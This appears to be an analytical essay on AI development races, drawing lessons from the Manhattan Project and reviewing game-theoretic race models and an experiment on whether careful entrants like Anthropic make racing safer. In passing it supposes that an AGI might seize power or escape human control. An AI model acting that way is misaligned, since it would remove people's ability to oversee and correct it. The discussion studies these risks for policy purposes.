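The Manhattan Project is the main historical example of people who feared a weapon and then helped build it first. In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more than one other, so a tiny start can release enormous energy. He saw the military use and kept the idea secret.

The secret lasted until the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Szilard wanted to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the physicists most likely to think of a chain reaction, not to publish, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently worked out that a chain reaction was possible, within about a week of one another. Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March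 and April 1939. On 29 April the Germans held a secret meeting on fission, and immediately afterwards they began a secret project in their war office.

The German project that worried Szilard was real. In a letter dated 2 August 1939 and signed by Einstein, he and Szilard told President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. They also recommended that he secure good ore, appoint someone to keep in touch with physicists, and help with funding (Library of Congress, 2020). Roosevelt didn't receive the letter until October.

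The letter did not start a crash programme. Ord writes that American work then spent three years, half the war, under a badly run committee with few resources. British scientists got ahead on the theory and sent over a report, which the committee's head filed away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and they both pressed the case in Washington. The United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three, 120 times as much.

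Fear of Germany peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, as they moved from research to production. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, quotes a June memo by Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about their progress and assumed they were as capable as his own side. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine but also self-serving, since he wanted the American programme to go faster.

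At almost the same time, Germany decided not to make a comparable effort. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armed forces needed the materials and labour for other things. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any definite possibility of error remained. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race, and in June he told some of them that it *had been* in one. In November the scientific head of an American mission searching captured sites in Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

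The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos that December. He recalled a dinner in March at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler, and once it became clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he saw no reason to stay. When his colleague James Chadwick passed on his request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying. The details were easy to refute and the chief conceded that the file was worthless, but he still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

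When Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Some had accepted a new purpose, to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have never lifted a finger".

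Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because in peacetime a government would have struggled to justify spending 0.4% of national income on one weapon. The estimate is speculative. Several countries had atomic projects, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years even without its spies. But Soviet urgency after 1945 was partly a response to the American bomb.

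One of Belfield's readers objected that this judges the scientists with hindsight, because when nobody knew what Hitler had, even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly was a good reason to build a bomb first. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written that the scientists were arguably right to join. His case is much stronger for 1944, when the evidence had changed but almost nobody left the project. He found the same failure to stop in the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A 1961 estimate put the number at four, against about forty American ones, but the build-up continued.

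Another reader pointed out that countries also underestimate their rivals. In an example from Belfield's essay, American officials expected the Soviets to need ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four. Belfield accepted that his cases don't show whether countries overestimate or underestimate their rivals more often.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI may be that a project can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. A frontier developer has employees, investors and customers who would all lose something if it stopped, so stopping would probably be at least as hard as it was for the Manhattan Project.

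The lesson of the mistake about Germany is harder to apply to AI companies. Compton was guessing about a secret project, but AI companies release their models, so anyone can compare them and see that OpenAI and Google are competing. Racing against an imaginary opponent is therefore a greater danger between the United States and China than between companies.

Ord lists other differences from the 1940s: the world is not on the brink of total war, new technologies like AI are not weapons in themselves, and companies may do much of the work that governments did then. The bomb also had no private customers, so one government could have cancelled it once its military purpose disappeared. If AI's military purpose disappeared, companies would still have a product to sell.

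Aschenbrenner and Belfield draw opposite lessons about secrecy from this history. In *lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner recalls that Szilard and his friends wanted to keep their results from the Nazis and that the physicist Niels Bohr refused. He warns that unless American AI companies protect their research, the leading Chinese AGI labs will in effect be in San Francisco and London. Belfield emphasises that secrecy silenced Rotblat and sustained the myth of the missile gap. They are mostly talking about different secrets, so a country can protect the details of a dangerous technology and still let its own scientists know whether they have a rival.

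### The case against national racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should race to AGI out of self-interest. Its supporters assume that AGI could be built soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the world), that national security depends on who gets it, and that others are racing or will. The two philosophers argue that racing is a bad idea even if most of this is true.

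The argument starts with the several ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. AGI might seize power, or its owners might misuse it. Rivals might start a war to prevent one country from getting it. A series of smaller disruptions could lead to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over control because each step helps them compete. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first danger. The others depend on things like treaties, laws and institutions, which people can't speed up much.

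Racing also undermines the research meant to make it safe. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the model fails. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to use each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Winning may also be worth less than it seems. A country a few months ahead might not be able to dominate anyone. If dominance requires a large lead, the leader has to keep rivals from stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale whose top level would stop the best-resourced states. A rival that can't steal the model might sabotage or bomb the data centre. AI that rapidly improves itself could create a bigger lead, but would also make it more likely that no human controls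 the result.

They summarise the argument in a payoff table. These are the payoffs for one country at each stage, where higher is better:

| What the two countries do | Supporters' view | After adding the risks of racing | After doubting the value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

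In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. The two philosophers say this is no longer true in the last column, because a country gains nothing by racing alone. But even there, racing is better if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back, so a country that couldn't influence its rival would still have a reason to race.

Their case therefore also needs the claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of racing if the first country does. With the final payoffs, holding back is better if the rival's chance of racing anyway is below 60%. With the supporters' original payoffs, that chance has to be below about 27%. The authors say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so these percentages are illustrative, but the decision still depends heavily on how rivals respond.

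Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks, argues in TIME (2023) that the arms race picture is misleading. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but in AI the winner may be the AI. She compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints, reasoning that someone else, Bob, might sprint and would be less careful. If a race is likely enough to break the ice, sprinting is a mistake even if Bob sprints. In the table, "both race" would then be worse than "only the rival races", and the reason for racing would disappear.

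Whether Grace is right depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much one more runner adds to the danger. If Bob alone is heavy enough to break the ice, staying behind doesn't save anyone. Her article mentions the second factor, along with how much going slower improves safety and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. She adds that people can talk, make commitments and ask governments for rules, and that researchers and investors may want to win a race whose outcome hardly matters to everyone else.

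Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between countries: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. They take the danger of war seriously because AI is harder to count than missiles, which can be photographed. Countries can easily disagree about whose AI is stronger, and both might enter a war expecting to win. They see some protection in the fact that many leaders still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and are unlikely to bomb a data centre over it. If so, successful warnings about superintelligence could make a preventive attack more likely, even as they make leaders more serious about the danger of losing control.

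### Would the race have come anyway?

AI is so profitable that companies might have raced to build it even without warnings or talk of China. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two races, one between around five companies and one between the two superpowers. The race among American companies is easier to explain by their desire for customers than by fear of China.

The timing favours the commercial explanation. Good and Wiener were writing about powerful machines in the 1960s, and in 2000 Yudkowsky was hoping for $100,000. If warnings alone could start a race, it should have begun much earlier. The enormous investments came after AI had become useful. But warnings could still have inspired some of the companies' founders, including OpenAI's, before there was much to sell.

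Founders' letters and investor pitches from those years would help settle this, especially if they show what the founders said privately about rivals and danger. For later years, the dates of companies' safety tests would help. If a company shortened its tests just after a rival launched a similar product, competition for customers is a likely cause. If it shortened them after news about a foreign project with no product in its market, fear of being beaten to AGI is more plausible. Researchers could also look at what happens when a feared rival turns out to be weak. Someone racing only out of fear should slow down, although the Manhattan Project shows that people can find new reasons to continue.

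The two explanations can both be right. A company that wants to sell AI has a good reason to tell Congress that regulation will help China, so commercial motives can produce race talk. That talk can then protect AI companies from rules that would slow all of them down. On present evidence, warnings and race talk probably explain only a small part of the money invested in AI, though they may explain more of why AI development is hard to slow down.

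American export policy suggests that the government does not think it is racing China for control of the world. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought it was in such a race would be unlikely to allow those sales.

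## What race models say about adding a careful competitor

A careful developer that joins a race may make it safer or may only give the others one more rival to beat. It is hard to tell which from observation, because nobody can see how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic. Economists and philosophers have built formal models instead. In each one, developers choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own. Few of the models include a careful entrant, but most contain enough to work out how one would affect the race.

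### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ that represents how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

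A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and winning is worth s to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra one-point chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so adding a second team raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50%.

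With n teams, each team's safety level is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, adding a third team lowers everyone's safety from µ/(2e) to µ/(3e). Cutting corners improves a team's chances as much as before, but the team now wins only a third of the time, so it is less likely to suffer from its own extra risk.

The model has two other information settings. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, all teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable team always wins, but its safety level can't exceed its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1. That would mean a chance of disaster just over 90%, but with an enmity of 1 the runner-up gets nothing from losing, so it would take the risk. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which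 leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

These are the chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

More teams and more enmity raise the danger throughout the table, and teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But adding a team can lower the danger when capability matters much more than cutting corners. If µ is 6, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, a third team lowers the danger from 3.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

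The 2013 model's finding about information depends on its rule that any lead, however small, guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which a small lead raises the probability of winning by varying amounts. It calls a race more decisive when a small lead raises that probability more, and finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn about each other's capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. Competition for AI customers looks less decisive, since several companies with similar models all have large businesses. If so, a careful company probably does less harm by publishing its models' capabilities than the 2013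 model suggests.

All the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have the same preferences, so an extra team is dangerous because it skimps on safety like the rest. We can use the same assumptions to work out what happens when a team that always takes complete precautions joins. Suppose it enters the two-team race in which nobody knows any team's capability and enmity is 1. The original teams lower their safety level from 0.50 to 0.48, and the chance of disaster stays at almost exactly 50%, whereas an ordinary third team would raise it to 67%. The careful team wins only about 4% of the time, so it rarely prevents a disaster and gives the others little reason to hurry.

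If the careful team joins a developer that was working alone, the danger rises from 0 to about 12%, because the first developer now has a rival to beat. An ordinary rival would raise it to 50%. In this model, entry raises the danger most when the entrant doesn't stay careful, and one that stays careful achieves very little once a race is under way.

### Everyone ends up equally reckless

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, changes who can cause the catastrophe. Each developer decides how much freedom to give its AI, which he calls x. More freedom makes the AI stronger, but past some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The most reckless developer therefore sets the danger for all of them, whether or not it is winning. Developer i's expected payoff is

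U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] × [x_i^α / (sum of all x_j^α)] × π_i − F(x_max)

Here x_max is the most freedom that any developer gives its AI, and F(x_max) is the chance that this much freedom is past the threshold. The fraction in the middle is the developer's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The exponent α is how sensitive that chance is to differences in freedom. If α is 10 and there are two developers, the one whose AI has 10% more freedom wins 72% of the time.

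The last symbol, π_i, is how much the developer values winning, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1. A developer with a value of 0.1 would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for a 10% chance of winning. A value of 0 means that winning doesn't justify any added risk. Polborn finds this attitude in Arthur Compton's first reaction to the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. He later settled on a risk limit of about three in a million.

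In any equilibrium where developers don't choose at random, they all choose the same x. The most reckless developer determines the level of danger, so a stricter developer lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It does better by loosening its rules to match the most reckless developer's, even if it cares very little about winning.

How reckless they all become depends only on the developer that values winning most, because it has the strongest reason to move ahead of the others. With N developers, they can settle on a level x below the maximum only if

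[(N − 1)/N²] × [π/(1 + π/N)] × α ≤ ε(x)

where π is now the highest value that anyone puts on winning. The right-hand side is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. The left-hand side measures how tempting it is to move ahead. With a prize value of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 10, it is 0.238 for two developers, 0.215 for three and 0.183 for four. A larger number means that developers need a greater fear of catastrophe to hold them back.

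If the danger rises in proportion to x, the safest equilibrium has a catastrophe probability of about 19% with two developers, 18% with three and 17% with four. These figures allow for a developer jumping well ahead of the rest, whereas the condition above covers only small steps. Polborn's own formula also covers only small steps, and it gives a slightly steeper fall in risk as developers are added. A single developer would choose a completely safe level because it wins the prize anyway. Adding a second developer therefore raises the risk from zero to about 19%, and later entrants lower it slightly.

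The decline is small compared with the effect of the contest itself. Tripling the sensitivity to 30 raises the two-developer figure from 19% to 42%. If the contest is sensitive enough, everyone gives their AI as much freedom as possible, even when they all think the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe. Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only careful one. The percentages above assume that developers settle on the safest equilibrium, which Polborn thinks is a natural assumption.

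In this model, if a careful developer joins a lone developer that values winning at 0.1, the danger rises from 0 to 19%, even if the entrant hardly cares about the prize. If it joins an existing race, the danger falls slightly, but it would fall just as much if a careless developer joined instead, provided that developer was no keener to win than those already there. In both cases, the careful entrant ends up giving its AI as much freedom as everyone else does.

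This assumes that developers can loosen their restraints for free. Polborn also discusses a version in which developers have to pay for a higher x, for example by investing more. A developer that values winning much less than its rivals may then stay behind them. Real AI development is closer to this version, since training a stronger model is expensive. But an entrant that stays behind doesn't reduce the danger either, because the leaders still determine how large it is.

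### Why more rivals can help in one model and hurt in another

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached a different conclusion about the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, and the risk rises.

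The number of rivals can change both what a developer gains by cutting corners and what it expects to lose. In the 2013 model, the gain stays the same as teams join, but the expected loss falls because a team suffers from its extra risk only if it wins, so danger rises. In Polborn's 2025 model, a reckless developer can trigger the catastrophe whether or not it is winning, and its own death is equally bad for it however many others die. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". The expected loss therefore hardly falls as rivals join, but the gain shrinks because a small step ahead is less likely to beat three rivals than one, so developers become slightly more careful.

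The 2026 model assumes that safety uses resources, while in Polborn's earlier model a developer can tighten its rules without using any. The 2026 model is the better guide to most safety work, because an AI company that tests a system for an extra month ties up staff and chips that could have been working on the next one. The earlier model may fit decisions such as whether to let an AI agent act without human approval, which a company can change without using more staff or chips.

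Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that this happens because a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they might as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk when there are more firms than the critical number, but lowers it when there are fewer, because the extra resources can leave room for safety as well as speed.

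This model is more favorable to careful developers than the earlier ones. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors slow down too, and everyone may be better off. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect and offer a safer route to AGI. UChicago Harris adds that firms may sincerely want industry-wide rules, because these relieve the pressure to match their rivals.

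But these results hold only if the other competitors believe the commitment, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause suggests that convincing commitments may be hard for a company to make. A public project with a legal duty to put safety first might find it easier because it doesn't depend on customers, though governments can also want to win the race.

### How much one careful lab achieves

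The size of the response matters as much as its direction. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) extends his single-developer model to several labs that compete during a takeoff period. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

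Slowing down gives safety research more time, so in the main scenario each extra month of delay lowers the total danger. Gan asks how large that benefit has to be before a lab accepts the delay. For a racing lab, the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The discount rate r, 0.25% a month, reflects the preference for earlier profits. The model multiplies it by the number of labs, N, because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The rest of the formula is the reward for beating the other labs. In the scenario, κ (7.5%) is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π (one half) is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. With three labs, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

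A common rule that sets the same pace for everyone has a hurdle of only 0.25%. It makes the labs count all the danger, and since they all arrive together, none of them gains a lead by hurrying. These are some of the results:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
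| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, one of them restrained | 0.06% at the restrained lab, 35% at the others | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Three labs under a common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One restrained lab lowers the danger from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the full common rule achieves. Its rivals slow down, but only from 50% to 35%. A voluntary promise by all three labs wouldn't hold in the model, because each would gain by breaking it. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

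The inputs are illustrative, and they include the table's most alarming figures. The 18 months and the 75% come from the same AI Futures Project scenario as in the single-developer model. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes three labs spend half their computing power on capability research, as in the scenario. The model therefore assumes that racing is this fast and this dangerous, and calculates what would happen under different incentives. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21.

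The full common rule is also very strict. Labs would have to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to stopping, for almost six years. A rule that allows at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, and it leaves the danger at 47%. That is a fairly modest improvement on the 57% that one restrained lab achieves alone, but each lab would give up much less than the lone lab, which loses almost all chance of winning.

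The effect of a careful entrant depends on whether it replaces a racing lab. If it becomes the third lab in place of one that would have raced, the danger is 57% instead of 75%. If it joins two racing labs and no other lab would have taken the third place, the danger rises from 53% to 57%. But this rise occurs because the model divides the danger equally among the labs, so when a third arrives, the original two each carry a smaller share and take more risks. If every lab instead brings a fixed amount of danger, the two racing labs behave almost exactly as they would without the careful one, because it is too slow to threaten them. This matches what a fully careful team does in the 2013 model.

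When one lab holds back slightly, its rivals may speed up rather than slow down. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow. But an extra month's lead may also improve their odds by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. In Gan's model with N labs, slight restraint slows rivals only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it. Any prize is enough with two labs, but it has to be more than three times that value with three labs and more than eight times with four. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. In his main scenario the prize is exactly at this threshold, so slight restraint has no effect on rivals, although a lot of restraint slows them. The encouraging result about credible commitments may therefore not apply to an industry with many developers and a modest prize for coming first.

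Gan finds that labs would also slow to the same pace as under the common rule if all of them published their capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's work would advance everyone's systems, so each would take account of the full danger. This is surprising because careful developers usually worry that publishing such research will speed others up. The result depends on complete and instant publication, since a careful lab that published while its competitors kept secrets would only help them. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same papers.

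### Believing oneself safer

People often assume that a terrible enough danger will make everyone stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if the catastrophe would hit everybody. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI now or let the other do it. If V is the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the damage from a catastrophe and p the probability that the system is safe, then in a winner-takes-all race

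- the player that deploys gets pV − (1 − p)D − I, and
- the player that waits gets −(1 − p)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is. If p is 0.9 and the cost is 9, a player deploys once AGI is worth more than 10. With possible damage of 1,000, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if AGI is worth more than about 121, and with damage of 10,000 the figure is about 1,121. A greater danger therefore leaves the decision to deploy unchanged and widens the range of cases in which players deploy something they expect to be harmful, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

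The result depends on the strong assumption that the rival deploys at once, with a system that is no safer, so a player who waits faces the same danger as one who deploys. If waiting gave both sides another year of safety research, D would no longer cancel, and a larger catastrophe would be a stronger reason to wait. Tan notes that in another model of an AGI race, where the players can still choose whether to begin, they may cooperate if the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first. His own model describes the last stage of a race, when each side already expects the other to go ahead.

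A careful developer makes the same comparison, but expects its own system to be safer than its rival's. That adds a term to the gain from going first:

D × (its own probability of safety − its rival's probability of safety)

Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the example with possible damage of 1,000, suppose a developer thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 89%. The premium is then 10, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the developer would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it, just to prevent the rival from going first. The premium grows with the damage a developer fears, so the people most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

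If the developer is right about both systems and the rival is about to deploy, hurrying reduces the danger. But both developers can believe they are the safer one, and then each has an extra reason to hurry and deploys sooner than it otherwise would. A difference of one percentage point, far smaller than anyone can measure, is enough to change the decision.

Tan suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause, or sharing the prize. In the model, as the second player's share approaches half, the advantage of going first disappears, and no value of AGI is high enough to justify deploying early just to beat the other player. A careful entrant could offer to share its gains, but that would reduce only its rival's reason to race, and the entrant would still have its own reason until the rival made the same promise.

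Competition can also make developers too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release their AI immediately or test it first. Their systems may share the same faults, so each firm can learn from what happens when the other releases. If being first is a large advantage, both may release too early. But if testing reveals little and a rival's release would reveal a lot, each may prefer to let the other take the risk, even when they would earn more in total if both released immediately. A careful company can therefore benefit from waiting and learning from its rival's mistakes. However, the model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which is realistic for many faulty products but not for an AI that has escaped human control.

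### An experiment with pairs of people

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026), people recruited online played the role of companies racing to develop a technology. The analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, both players in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and this was more likely the more often they had chosen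 Unsafe. For a winner who had chosen it every time, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People were about as careful when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, though the researchers had predicted they would be more careful at 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

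Both predictions were wrong, so the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as when the opponent had chosen Safe. The estimate ranges from about 1.8 to 2.4 times, depending on what else the analysis includes.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind went with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that estimates one effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the evidence for that is also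 weak. The experiment suggests that people who fell behind took more risks in some situations, but it doesn't establish this as a general rule.

Players' responses to their opponents are more relevant to careful entrants. If an unsafe choice encourages the other player to be unsafe, a safe choice may encourage them to be safe. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tended to copy whichever strategies paid best. With a maximum risk of 10%, choosing Unsafe every time was the best strategy. With a maximum of 90%, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move. So a player who starts carefully but matches an opponent's unsafe choices can do well when the risk is high enough. This strategy is closer to Anthropic's current policy, which depends partly on what competitors do, than to an unconditional promise to stop.

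The patterns don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, since both depend on what happened earlier in the game. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas AI companies can hide how carefully they test a model. The biggest difference from the models is that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In a real race towards dangerous AI, the careful competitor could suffer too, which might make people less willing to stay patient with a reckless one.

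### What the models leave out

In all these models except those with a public project, the modeller decides how many developers there are, and the developers only decide how to behave. Founding a careful company in these models therefore can't inspire another one, attract investors to the industry or persuade a government that a race has begun. If it does any of these things in reality, the models underestimate the harm of entering.

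The models also leave out most of the benefits that careful builders hope for. None of them includes a developer that invents a safety method its rivals copy. Gan comes closest by considering what happens if safety research becomes more productive at every lab. If it is 25% more productive, the danger in the three-lab race falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the labs didn't respond to the lower risk by racing faster. If safety research is twice as productive, the danger falls to 44%. An entrant whose methods doubled productivity at every lab would therefore do more good than one that merely holds back, which lowers the danger to 57%, and it could do so while competing at full speed. But the model doesn't cover whether rivals would adopt the methods, or whether a careful company has to be at the frontier to invent them.

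These models also leave out a lab's influence on the law, although in them a binding rule reduces the danger far more than any single developer can. In Gan's figures, a fourth racing lab raises the danger from 75% to 81%, while the full common rule lowers it to 6%. The lab's entry would therefore leave the danger unchanged if it made that rule about 8 percentage points more likely to pass. For the weaker rule, which allows at most a year's delay, the required increase would be about 18 points.

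## What followed when safety-minded founders started AI companies

In the AI industry, unlike in most race models, the creation of one company has several times prompted people to start another. Between 2010 and 2024, people who said they were worried about the dangers of AI founded DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, and each company after DeepMind was partly a reaction to an earlier one. It's harder to tell whether these companies also made their rivals hurry, because that depends on what Google and others would have done without them.

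### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had written his PhD thesis on superintelligence, and a pre-ChatGPT post on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls him a very early supporter of AI safety. Hassabis has said that as developers approach superintelligence, it might be best to pause work on performance and analyse the systems in minute detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. A company can only do that if no competitor is about to overtake it. Astral Codex Ten speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the field's talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders. If so, its founders were trying to avoid having competitors at all, more than to counter a particular company.

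Warnings about AI helped these companies get started. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been crucial in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his company's harshest critics, but he was in a good position to know why people started OpenAI.

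Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The sale gave DeepMind, which wanted to build AGI, the money and computers of one of the world's richest companies. It also alarmed people who shared its founders' worries about safety but didn't trust Google.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* includes the message in its collection of emails from court filings and OpenAI's website.

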